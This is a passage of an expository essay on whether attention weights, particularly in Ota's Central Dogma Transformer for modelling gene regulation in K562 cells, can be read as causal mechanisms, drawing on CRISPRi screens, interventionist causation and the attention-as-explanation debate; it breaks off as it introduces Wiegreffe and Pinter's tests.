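# Whether attention weights in a scientific model can be read as causal mechanism

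## Attention weights, gene regulation and what counts as a mechanism

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one element of a neural network's input draws on another. The network computes new weights for every input, and anyone who has the model can print them as a map showing, for example, which stretches of DNA a gene drew on most. Some scientists want to read these maps causally. They arrange a model's layers in the order in which causes run in their field, hoping that a large weight will then mark a real causal link. The fullest example is the model in Ota's *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026), which was built to follow genetic information from DNA to RNA to protein.

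Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can be read as causal mechanism. Critics doubt that the weights explain even the model's own output, and even if they do, what the model computes may be false of the cell. To follow the dispute, readers need some arithmetic, a little molecular biology and a definition of "cause" that an experiment can check.

### How attention works

A neural network stores each element of its input (a word, a gene, a stretch of DNA) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer updates one element's vector by mixing in information from other elements. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the version now in general use, together with the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout. From each vector the layer makes new ones, by multiplying it with matrices whose entries training has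 adjusted. The element that receives information supplies a query. Every element that it might draw on supplies a key and a value. Query and key together fix the weight, and the weight then multiplies the value:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q is a query, each row of K a key and each row of V a value. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pairing of a query with a key. The layer computes each score by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, so vectors that point the same way tend to score high. It then divides the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key. Without this step, scores in a model with long vectors could grow so large that the gradients used in training would be close to zero. Softmax turns the scores for one query into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and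 dividing each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to 1.

This example uses one gene and three DNA positions, A, B and C, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each value is a single number to keep the sums short.

| Position | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
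| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output for the gene is the sum of the last column, about 0.56. Position A has by far the largest weight, but B supplies nearly nine tenths of the output, so someone who saw only the weights would pick the wrong position as the main contributor.

The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so they are hard to read as effects. If A is removed from the input, softmax divides the whole total between B and C, at 0.73 and 0.27, and the output rises to 1.46. So A affects this model's output almost entirely by taking weight away from B, rather than through its own value. In a working model the values are also vectors (64 numbers each in the original transformer), and later layers determine which of those numbers matter, so contributions are harder to read off the table than they are here.

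A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices and weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, arguing that a single head would average away distinctions between different kinds of relation. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. Because that matrix can amplify one head's output and nearly erase another's, the average of the weights over heads, which people often plot, may count a head that barely affects the layer's output as much as one that dominates it.

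The layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, x + Sublayer(x). The layer then rescales the sum and passes it on. If the gene in the example came in with the number 3, the sum is 3.56, most of which doesn't come from DNA. The residual connection is therefore a bypass, a route by which information reaches the output without passing through the layer being interpreted. Later layers could in principle predict from the gene's identity alone, even though the attention weights would still sum to 1 and could still be plotted as a map.

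Self-attention lets elements of one kind, such as the words in a sentence, take information from each other, while cross-attention lets them take information from elements of another kind. The original transformer used cross-attention for translation, where the German words took information from the English ones. Ota computes queries from genes and keys and values from DNA positions, so each gene gets a row of weights over the DNA. But self-attention layers first mix information across the positions, so by the time a gene draws on position A, the vector there may already hold much information from B and C.

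Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret, and noted that some heads behaved in ways that seemed related to the grammar of the sentence. That attention weights in a model of cells show how genes regulate each other is a much larger claim than this modest remark about language.

### Genes, enhancers and how to silence them

DNA is a long molecule whose sequence of four chemical bases carries inherited information. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a step called transcription. For most of the genes discussed here, the cell then uses the RNA as a template to build a protein, and proteins carry out most of the cell's functions. The path from DNA to RNA to protein is called the "central dogma" of molecular biology.

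Nearly all cells in a body hold the same DNA. A blood cell differs from a nerve cell mainly in which genes it transcribes, and how much. Each gene has a promoter at its start, where the transcription machinery assembles. Enhancers are stretches of DNA elsewhere that increase a gene's transcription, sometimes from very far away. The review *CRISPR-Based Approaches for the High-Throughput Characterization of Long Non-Coding RNAs* describes work by Fulco and colleagues that found elements regulating two genes from up to 1.9 million bases away. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to promoters and enhancers and turn transcription up or down. CTCF, another DNA-binding protein, helps fold DNA into loops, which can bring a distant enhancer close to a promoter or keep the two apart.

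Most catalogues of enhancers rely on indirect signs, such as the chemical marks that active enhancers tend to carry. *Genome-wide Cas9-mediated screening of essential non-coding regulatory elements* uses a list of 13,539 potential enhancers from the public ENCODE project, identified in K562, a laboratory line of human leukaemia cells. Much of the evidence on gene regulation comes from K562, so that evidence is primarily about one type of cancer cell.

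A more direct method is CRISPRi. Researchers disable the DNA-cutting activity of the protein Cas9 and attach a part that represses transcription. A short guide RNA brings the assembly to a chosen sequence. *A Myb enhancer-guided analysis of basophil and mast cell differentiation* reports that the assembly closes up the DNA there across a window of 1,000 to 2,000 bases. Researchers then measure how much RNA the nearby genes still produce. They usually state the result as a log fold change, the logarithm of the ratio of expression with silencing to expression without it. In base 2, a value of −1 means that expression halved, 0 that it did not change, and −0.32 that it fell by a fifth.

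A screen does this for many sequences at once. *CRISPRi screening in cultured human astrocytes uncovers distal enhancers* targeted 979 candidate enhancers in one population of brain cells. For each candidate, the researchers compared cells whose guides targeted it with cells whose guides did not, and checked every expressed gene within 500,000 bases.

Few of the candidate links between elements and genes have been confirmed. *Multicenter integrated analysis of noncoding CRISPRi screens* (2024) draws on 108 screens with more than 540,000 perturbations, and works from 332 confirmed links in K562 cells. Many of the effects are small. CRISPRi also has a coarser resolution than the models. Ota divides the DNA into positions of about 130 bases, and one CRISPRi perturbation silences roughly ten of them together, so it cannot show which one mattered.

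### Cause and mechanism

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, uses this example to define causation in terms of intervention. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change in X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. If someone set the barometer's needle with a random number generator, storms would occur as before, and the needle's position would no longer correlate with them. X causes Y if the relation between them survives at least some interventions on X.

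The chemical marks on enhancers can behave like the barometer. *Multiplex, single-cell CRISPRa screening for cell type specific regulatory elements* includes 25 sequences whose marks strongly predicted enhancer activity in K562 cells, although silencing them in an earlier screen had not detectably changed any gene's expression. In contrast, *A Myb enhancer-guided analysis of basophil and mast cell differentiation* reports that silencing an enhancer near the mouse gene *Myb* lowered *Myb* RNA in a mast cell line, though not in a macrophage-like line. This enhancer is a cause of *Myb* expression in the mast cells on Woodward's definition, which requires the relation to hold under some interventions in some range of conditions, but not everywhere.

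CRISPRi only approximates an ideal intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, also by Woodward, requires among other things that the intervention affect Y only through X. A guide RNA that also binds elsewhere in the genome breaks this rule, because the second site may be what changes the downstream gene's expression.

The same entry shows why correlations alone cannot settle the matter, however many of them one collects. Let X be the level of a transcription factor, Y the activity of an enhancer and Z the expression of a gene (the biological reading is added here; the algebra is the entry's). In one model the factor drives the enhancer, and both drive the gene:

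Y = aX + U  
Z = bX + cY + V

U and V stand for everything left out. Substituting the first line into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. In this version, the enhancer has no influence on the gene. The two models fit every measurement of X, Y and Z equally well, and differ only in what they predict when someone sets Y from outside. Silencing the enhancer changes Z by c times the change in Y in the first model, but has no effect on Z in the second.

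Knowing that something is a cause does not mean knowing its mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the usual definition of a mechanism: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end.

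In the textbook case, the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. This is a causal relation, and it can be tested by adding lactose. The mechanism is that a repressor protein sits on the DNA beside the enzyme genes and blocks transcription until a molecule formed from lactose binds to the repressor and disables it. Woodward notes that lactose works by removing an obstacle, with no obvious transfer of energy to the enzymes, but his definition still counts it as a cause. He also requires that it be possible in principle to change one part of a mechanism without changing how the others behave.

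The *Myb* experiments point to some of the entities involved. After silencing the whole enhancer, the researchers cut it at a site where the transcription factors TAL1 and GATA1 can bind, and *Myb* RNA fell partially. Machamer and colleagues hold that a diagram of the form A→B→C explains something only to the extent that we can say which activity each arrow stands for, such as binding, blocking or unwinding. An attention weight is at best an unlabelled arrow. Even if a large weight between a gene and a DNA position marked a true cause, it would not show which activity connects them.

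### From the weight to the model, and from the model to the cell

Machamer and colleagues use the central dogma as an example of a mechanism schema, an abstract outline for others to fill in. They note that a programmer can write the schema as an algorithm, and that the running program is then an actual mechanism of a very different kind. A transformer arranged along the central dogma is also such a mechanism, with its own causes and effects among vectors and matrices. Mechanistic interpretability studies these causes and effects. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) define the field in its narrow sense as the search for causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output. Finding such a mechanism explains something about the network but doesn't establish that the cell works the same way.

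Inferring biology from an attention weight therefore requires two assumptions, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the weight shows what drives the model's output, which makes the explanation faithful to the model. The second is that what the model computes also holds in the cell, which makes it true of the domain.

Red blood cells need the gene *SLC25A37* to handle iron. The gene has a cluster of three enhancers, and *Dissecting super-enhancer hierarchy based on chromatin interactions* describes how researchers deleted them singly and in combination and found that one accounted for the vast majority of the cluster's effect. Suppose a model is trained on undisturbed cells, in which all three enhancers are always active together. It could predict the gene's expression equally well from any of them, so it might give a large attention weight and a large value to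 one of the weak ones. Changing that enhancer in the model's input would then change the prediction, so the weight would correctly show what the model uses, but deleting the enhancer in a cell would have little effect on the gene's expression.

Suppose instead that the weight falls on the dominant enhancer, but the value there is close to zero, as for position A in the table, and the prediction comes from the gene's identity through the residual connection. The map agrees with the deletion experiment but is wrong about how the model makes its prediction. This error is easier to miss than the previous one, because a biologist who checks the map against known enhancers will find that they match.

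The gap also appears in measurements. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studied Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs and do not use attention weights. One version breaks the correlations between inputs when it varies them, and the other keeps those correlations. The researchers trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left body mass index out of the model. Because body mass index correlates with waist size and the other inputs, the version that keeps correlations still gave it some of the credit, which is false as a description of the model.

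The same behaviour helped for other purposes. The team took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. The version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40 than the version that breaks them. The correlation-breaking version did better on loan applications, where applicants who changed the features it ranked highest lowered their predicted risk of default far more than those who used the other version's ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes this as a well-known tension in the field.

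Being "true to the data" is a weaker standard than being true of the domain. A method that spreads credit over correlated inputs would partly credit the barometer for a storm it doesn't cause. In the leukaemia test, the method produced a better shortlist of genes, which is useful for planning experiments. But where several genes rise and fall together, it cannot identify which of them the drug response depends on, because that requires making a change in the cells.

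## The case for building the domain's structure into the model

The Central Dogma Transformer (CDT) learns from experiments that make such changes, specifically CRISPRi screens in K562 cells. Ota, an independent researcher, released the first version, CDT-I, in January 2026, followed by CDT-II and CDT-III. He wants the model to predict the screens well, but he offers it mainly as an example of how to build AI for science.

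### Models for a task and models of a mechanism

Ota calls a model task-oriented if its designers optimise it for a task without regard for how its internal representations relate to the domain's structure. He accepts this approach for engineering and names language models and autonomous driving as successes, but he objects that scientists want to know why a cell responds as it does. A neural network with enough capacity can reproduce almost any relation between inputs and outputs, usually in many different ways. If training rewards only the output, there is no particular reason for any quantity inside the network to correspond to, say, an enhancer acting on a gene. He concludes that a task-oriented model can't give insight into mechanism, however accurate it becomes.

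In a mechanism-oriented model, the designer lays out the computation to mirror the domain. CDT's attention layers follow the order of the central dogma, from DNA to RNA to protein. Ota expects this layout to act as an inductive bias, steering training towards biologically plausible solutions, and to give each weight a meaning. In the layer where genes draw on DNA positions, a large weight would indicate that the model associates that position with the regulation of that gene.

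He contrasts this with two common ways of combining different kinds of data. Some models join the DNA, RNA and protein vectors into one long vector, which makes it hard to trace what came from which. Others let every kind of element draw on every other kind, so a large weight between two elements may reflect a correlation with no direction.

Ota (2026), in *Central Dogma Transformer II*, compares the model to a microscope, with accurate predictions as a sign that the instrument works and the attention maps as what a biologist looks at through it. The journal version adds that an opaque but accurate model may be acceptable in many applications but not in biology, where the goal is to understand the mechanism.

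The newsletter essay *Why Interpretable Models Outperform Black Boxes in Biology* argues more broadly for interpretable models, drawing on laboratory practice. One classifier might predict with 95% accuracy which tumours will respond to a treatment, but with no explanation. Another might reach only 88% but link treatment failure to low oxygen and few immune cells in the tumour, which gives researchers something to measure next. The essay also argues that models built on mechanisms carry over better to new patients, because the mechanism stays the same when the hospital and the sequencing equipment change. It quotes the geneticist George Church, who prefers interpretable models partly because black boxes "tend to include artifacts, dead ends".

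The essay's percentages are illustrative. Its typical interpretable model is a signature of five genes, which anyone can read in full, whereas CDT-I has about 60 million trainable parameters. Claiming the same advantages for a network of that size requires showing that some part of it can be read on its own. Ota takes the attention maps to be that part.

### How information passes through CDT-I

CDT-I starts from embeddings, vectors that other models have already learned to compute. Ota keeps them frozen, which means that training CDT never changes them. They come from models of each molecule:

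- For DNA he uses Enformer, a network trained to predict features such as open chromatin and protein binding from sequence. It takes in 196,608 bases centred on an enhancer and produces a vector for each of 896 positions in the middle 114,688.
- For RNA he uses scGPT, which learned from 33 million human cells. It supplies one vector for each of 2,360 genes.
- For protein he uses ProteomeLM, which learned from 32,000 proteomes (the full sets of proteins of different organisms). It supplies one vector for the protein that each gene encodes.

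The frozen models have around 712 million parameters between them, so training only the layers on top takes little compute, and Ota did it on a single graphics processor. A better DNA model could also replace Enformer without rebuilding the whole model. The drawback is that the RNA and protein vectors are identical in every sample, so only the DNA changes from one enhancer to the next.

The model first projects all the vectors to a length of 768 numbers. It then applies self-attention to each molecule separately, with two layers for DNA and one each for RNA and protein. Ota hopes to read the DNA maps as interactions between enhancers and promoters, the RNA map as genes that the cell regulates together, and the protein map as proteins that work in the same complex or pathway.

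Two cross-attention layers follow, and these carry most of the argument:

RNA′ = RNA + CrossAttention(queries: RNA; keys and values: DNA)  
Protein′ = Protein + CrossAttention(queries: Protein; keys and values: RNA′)

The first layer produces a map with 2,360 rows, one per gene, and 896 columns, one per DNA position. If a gene's attention were spread equally over all positions, each weight would be about 0.0011. The second layer uses RNA′, the RNA vectors that already include information from DNA, so any DNA information the proteins receive at this stage comes through RNA. Each protein can receive information from the RNA of every gene, not just the gene that encodes it. Ota's reason is that the amount of a protein in a cell also depends on how efficiently the cell translates the RNA and how fast it breaks the protein down, and other genes influence both.

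A component called the Virtual Cell Embedder then pools the results. For each molecule, it has one trained query that condenses all the positions, genes or proteins into a single vector. A small network fuses the three vectors into one, meant to represent the state of the whole cell, and a prediction head turns that into estimated effects on gene expression. The training loss uses only the estimate for the gene that the experiment measured.

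The embedder receives the DNA vectors directly, as well as RNA′ and Protein′, so DNA information has three paths to the prediction. Ota presents the direct path as a strength because it preserves the original DNA information alongside the processed versions, but it also lets DNA information reach the prediction without passing through either of the cross-attention layers he wants to interpret.

### Why genes supply the queries and nothing flows back

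Ota makes genes the receivers of information from DNA because regulatory DNA determines how strongly a gene is active. Each gene therefore supplies a query, which is used to find the DNA positions relevant to it. Each gene also divides a fixed total of weight among the candidate positions, which suits a biologist looking for a particular gene's enhancers. If the DNA positions supplied the queries, each position would divide its total among the genes, and the layer would update the DNA vectors instead of the gene vectors. Proteins likewise supply the queries in the second layer because their abundance depends on RNA.

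Real cells also have feedback, since the transcription factors that regulate genes are themselves proteins, but Ota deliberately leaves it out of the model. For example, the gene *GFI1B* encodes a transcription factor. If proteins could pass information back to DNA in the model, a large weight between *GFI1B* and a stretch of DNA could mean either that the DNA regulates *GFI1B* or that the GFI1B protein binds there. Ota argues that with one-way flow, "each attention weight has a single, defined biological interpretation". He concedes that this makes the model less flexible and suggests that a protein-to-DNA layer could be added in future.

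The model's one-way connections define how people should read a weight, but the cells that supplied the training data had feedback. If GFI1B binds near an enhancer and the two vary together, training may enlarge a weight for that reason. That weight will look the same on the map as one that marks regulation in the intended direction.

### What CDT-II and CDT-III changed

The RNA vectors in CDT-I are fixed, so its cross-attention weights were nearly uniform and left little to interpret. In CDT-II, Ota replaced the fixed vectors with each cell's measured expression of 2,361 genes, combined with a learned vector for each gene's identity. He removed the protein layers and kept Enformer for the DNA around the silenced site. The new model is smaller, with about 21 million parameters, and predicts how the expression of all 2,361 genes changes. Ota trained it on 13,620 cells and validated it on another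 2,037. In the validation cells, CRISPRi had silenced one of five genes (*GFI1B*, *CD52*, *TFRC*, *CD44* and *TNFSF9*) that were never targeted in the training cells.

Ota thinks the way he set up this task matters a lot. The model receives expression levels and must predict changes in expression, but it is never given the levels in undisturbed cells. He argues that to predict how gene B changes when someone silences locus A, the model must learn how A and B are related. An earlier version of the paper states that "the task leaves no shortcut".

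The definition of the target makes this doubtful. If x is a gene's expression in a cell and m its average in undisturbed cells, the model has to predict

log₂(x + 1) − log₂(m + 1)

The input contains x in logarithmic form, and m is the same for every cell, so the model can learn m as a constant for each gene. In principle, the model could achieve much of its accuracy by copying each gene's own expression from the input and subtracting that constant, without using any relation between A and B. Ota replies that the model's prediction for the same cell changes with the DNA it receives, and that levels and changes are different quantities. The change in prediction shows that the DNA has some influence on the output, but not how much of the accuracy depends on it.

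CDT-III adds protein back to the model. Its first stage, named after the nucleus, is CDT-II with its trained weights. The second stage, named after the cytosol (the fluid outside the nucleus, where cells make most of their proteins), combines the first stage's pooled output with measured levels of 189 proteins, which draw on the RNA through cross-attention. The model then predicts changes in both RNA and protein. Predicting both makes biological sense because the two can change in opposite directions, as they did after CRISPRi silenced *CD52* for 8 of the 12 genes whose RNA had changed noticeably.

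| | CDT-I | CDT-II | CDT-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA input | Frozen Enformer vectors around an enhancer | Frozen Enformer vectors around the silenced site | As in CDT-II |
| RNA input | Frozen scGPT vectors, the same in every sample | Measured expression in each cell | As in CDT-II |
| Protein input | Frozen ProteomeLM vectors, the same in every sample | None | Measured levels of 189 proteins |
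| Cross-attention | DNA to RNA, RNA to protein | DNA to RNA | DNA to RNA, RNA to protein |
| Prediction | Effect of an enhancer on a target gene | RNA changes in 2,361 genes | RNA changes in 2,361 genes and changes in 189 proteins |

The two-stage design resembles the cell, where transcription and translation happen in different compartments. Five variants of CDT-III that fused all three molecules in a single stage predicted RNA much worse, with a correlation of at most 0.37, against 0.64 for the two-stage design. A difference in training would explain this gap more simply than the more lifelike layout does. The single-stage variants needed a fusion layer of a different shape, so they couldn't reuse the trained one from CDT-II and had to learn it from scratch.

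### What the attention maps recovered

Most of the evidence that the maps contain real biology comes from CDT-II. Ota revised several figures between versions of the paper; the results below are from the latest version.

The first concerns *GFI1B*. Ota ranked all 2,361 genes by their weight in this gene's row of the RNA self-attention layer, and separately by how much their expression changed in the experiment when CRISPRi silenced *GFI1B*. The top 100 genes in each ranking had 28 in common. Two random lists of 100 would share 4.2 on average (100 × 100 / 2,361), so this is a 6.6-fold enrichment, and the probability of so large an overlap by chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Several genes that control cell division rank near the top, which fits *GFI1B*'s known role in developing blood cells. No training cell had *GFI1B* as its target, so the model can't have memorised the answer from cells in which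 it was silenced.

The direction of the weights may not match the experiment, though. The *GFI1B* row shows which genes *GFI1B* draws on. In the cross-attention layer, Ota treats the element that draws on others as the one being regulated. Read the same way, the row should list the regulators of *GFI1B*, but the experiment measured the genes that respond to it. Ota describes the self-attention layer as capturing co-regulation, which has no direction, and this removes the conflict. But then the overlap supports only the weaker claim that the genes with large weights are somehow associated with *GFI1B*.

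Ota compared the cross-attention layer's weights with ENCODE's maps of regulatory DNA in K562 cells. Around each of the five held-out genes, he took the tenth of DNA positions with the largest weights (89 of 896) and checked whether they coincided with five features: open chromatin, CTCF binding, and three chemical marks typical of promoters and enhancers. One of the 25 gene-feature pairs couldn't be tested because the mark was absent from the window. Of the other 24, 23 showed an overlap that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The strongest was for open chromatin around *GFI1B*, where the odds of finding it were 201 times as high at the top positions as elsewhere. The overlaps held when he took the top 5% or 20% instead, and when he shifted the attention profile along the DNA to check that neighbouring positions with similar weights weren't inflating the result.

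He then extended the CTCF comparison to all 28 genes that the screen had targeted, using a separate set of CTCF measurements. On average, CTCF sites were 7.67 times as common among the top tenth of positions as expected by chance. The median was 8.57, and 26 of the 28 genes scored above 2. These scores are very high, since the maximum is 10, which a gene reaches when all its CTCF sites are in the top tenth. But some are based on little data. *TFRC*, for example, scores 10 but has only two CTCF sites in its window. CDT-III has a mean of 8.59, about 12% higher than the latest CDT-II figure of 7.67. The 30% improvement announced with CDT-III is relative to an earlier CDT-II figure of 6.6.

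CTCF helps fold DNA into loops, and Ota finds it striking that a model without any data on folding gives CTCF sites so much weight. He suggests that the model may be learning about DNA's three-dimensional arrangement from sequence alone. However, Enformer's training data included measurements of CTCF binding, so its vectors probably mark these sites before CDT-II begins to learn. Ota acknowledges that the vectors already encode regulatory elements. He answers that a projection and two self-attention layers, all trained on the CRISPRi data, transform the vectors considerably before they reach the cross-attention layer. The architecture does include these steps, but the marks may well pass through them intact.

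The last result is a group of genes that appeared in two attention maps. Ota ran a network-clustering algorithm separately on the RNA self-attention map and the cross-attention map. One cluster in the first had 679 genes, one in the second had 165, and both were rich in genes that process RNA, for instance by splicing it. They shared 132 genes, compared with about 47 expected by chance. The cross-attention layer computes its queries from the output of the self-attention layer, so genes with similar vectors after the first layer will have similar queries in the second and tend to cluster there too. The two maps are therefore not independent evidence, although Ota calls the attention mechanisms independent and treats their agreement as a sign that the group is real. The group probably is real, since its members have related functions, but the second map adds less support than an independent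 measurement would.

### The argument in four premises

Others had wired networks after biology before, and Ota's case for doing so is spread over several papers. It amounts to four premises:

1. The model's layout mirrors the order of causes in the cell. Information goes from DNA to RNA to protein and never back.
2. Training then gives each part of the model the role of its counterpart in the cell. To predict what happens when someone silences a stretch of DNA, the model has to represent how DNA regulates genes, and the layout provides the DNA-to-RNA layer for this.
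3. The attention weights show that role. Whoever reads the weights in the DNA-to-RNA layer sees which positions the model treats as regulating which genes.
4. Accurate predictions and agreement with known biology confirm that all this has happened.

If the four hold, a large weight marks a regulatory link, even in parts of the map that no one has tested. Ota describes the final step as calibration. His fullest example uses gradient attribution, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the output. For *TFRC*, the target of an antibody in clinical trials, the genes it picked out fell into ten functional categories. Five matched effects that researchers had seen in patients or in the laboratory, such as anaemia. He treats these as a check on the instrument and the other five as new predictions, including a form of stress in the part of the cell that folds proteins.

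The premises need different kinds of support. Before any training, one can examine whether the layout follows the causes by looking at the model's design and at cell biology. No experiment on cells can establish that the weights show what the model computes, because that is a claim about faithfulness to the model. The second premise connects these two. A layer through which genes draw on DNA could come to represent regulation, but the layout alone doesn't prevent it from carrying other information that lowers the training error. So Ota relies heavily on the fourth premise, and takes CDT-II's accuracy as a sign that the model has picked up the right regulatory relationships. This works to the extent that a model with the wrong structure would have predicted worse or matched the known biology less well.

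### Hypotheses or direct readouts

In the paper on CDT-I, Ota cautions that the associations in the attention maps are "not guaranteed to be causal or mechanistically correct", and calls them starting points for investigation. He explains that a position can have a large weight because it supplies useful context, without driving the prediction. The eight heads in a layer can also show very different patterns, and it isn't obvious which of them a biologist should read. When he compared the 20 DNA positions with the largest weights to the 20 with the largest gradients, the two sets shared only 2.2 positions on average.

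He interprets the mismatch as a difference between what the model takes into account and what determines its output. He recommends using attention maps for broad exploration and gradients to pick out candidates, as in his detailed study of the gene *FNDC5*. Researchers would then compare the candidates with existing data before testing them, for example by deleting a site from the DNA. He stresses that looking up a candidate in a database does not replace that experiment.

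Ota repeats in the CDT-II paper that attention weights need careful interpretation. He says he relies on external validation, meaning agreement with the screens and with ENCODE, and doesn't use attention as an explanation after the fact. In an earlier version, he warned that attention "should not be interpreted as causal without experimental follow-up". In the latest version, he also describes the maps as "direct readouts of regulatory organization", which is hard to reconcile with these cautions.

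The weaker of the two claims here is that attention maps are a good source of hypotheses. A laboratory that could test only 100 genes for a response to *GFI1B* would find 28 of the 100 strongest responders by using CDT-II's list, compared with about 4 by using a random one. The list is useful however it was produced, so this claim could hold even if training had given the layers quite different roles from the ones Ota intended. But if a simpler method produces an equally good list, the list's usefulness is no reason to favor CDT-II's layout.

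The strong claim is that the weights themselves identify which elements regulate which genes. This requires all four premises to hold for the particular weight being read. An enrichment is an average over many weights, so it doesn't establish the premises for any single one. Of the 100 genes with the largest weights for *GFI1B*, 72 were not among the 100 strongest responders. Some of those 72 may respond more weakly and others may not respond at all, but the attention map doesn't distinguish between them.

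## The case that attention weights are not explanations, and the replies

Researchers disputed Ota's third premise, that the weights show what the model computes, years before he built CDT. In the 2010s attention spread through language processing because it made networks more accurate. People soon also used it to explain predictions, usually by highlighting the words with the largest weights. In 2019 two groups independently tested whether the networks relied on the highlighted words.

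### Changing the weights and keeping the prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained some networks to classify texts, such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and others to answer questions or compare sentences. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary. They processed each text in both directions, so the vector they produced for each word could hold information about every other word. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

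If the weights explain the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradient attribution and with the change in the prediction when a word was left out. They measured how well the word rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the recurrent networks, attention's average correlation with the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks, and with the leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

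In a much simpler network, where each word's vector depended on that word alone, attention weights correlated with the gradients at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the weaker correlations in the more complex network came from mixing words before the attention layer. After mixing, the vector that receives a weight may describe the whole sentence, but highlighted text shows that weight on a single word.

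In their second experiment, they overwrote the weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the altered ones on "was", yet the network's score stayed at 0.01. They found very different weights within these limits for a large share of the texts. The main exception was discharge summaries that the network classified as diabetic. A few words in these summaries almost always indicate diabetes, and reducing their weight did change the prediction.

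In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) instead tested whether a network's decision changed when they removed the sentence with the largest attention weight. Their networks sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic. In the main version, the last attention layer assigned weights to sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. The researchers set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. The decision changed in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it even less often, so the weights did carry some information. Redundancy explains part of the result, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

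To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, then did the same in order of gradient. The better ranking needs fewer removals. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words needed fewer removals than the recurrent ones, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

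### Why different weights can give the same output

Some of these results follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose positions A and B both have the value 2 and C has the value 0.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Output | Output if A is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Weights of A and B swapped | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.33 |

Any other way of splitting 0.7 between A and B also gives 1.4. A biologist would name A as the gene's main regulator from the first row and B from the second, even though the layer's output is the same in both. Different weights can also give the same output when the values are unequal. If the values are 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

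Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved the general case in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. If each value is a vector of d numbers, new weights must satisfy d equations to leave a head's output unchanged, and one more to keep their sum at 1. With more than d + 1 positions, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can all change slightly without any becoming negative. In BERT, a widely used language model, d is 64, so the problem affects any text of more than 65 tokens (words or pieces of words). CDT-I has 896 DNA positions. If it divides its 768 numbers evenly among its eight heads, d is 96, and a gene's weights in one head can vary in at least 799 independent directions without affecting that head's output.

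Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and reading only the rest, which they call effective attention. In the table above, this gives A and B 0.35 each and C 0 in both rows. When they applied it to BERT, a peak of attention on a punctuation-like separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Effective weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

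However, a trained network computes only one set of weights for each input, and it could never produce many of the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the head's own computation could generate it. The table's last column shows why the source of the weights matters. Both sets of weights give an output of 1.4 on the intact input. If A is missing, softmax divides A's share between B and C, and the output falls to 0.5 with the original weights but only to 1.33 with the swapped ones. The original weights correctly indicate that this network depends more on A than on B, which nobody could tell from the intact output alone.

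### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's first experiment convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for altered weights separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. The search was also easy, because the network reduces an average film review of 179 words to a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a weight map can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They ran four tests on the same kind of recurrent network, using Jain and Wallace's yes-or-no tasks.

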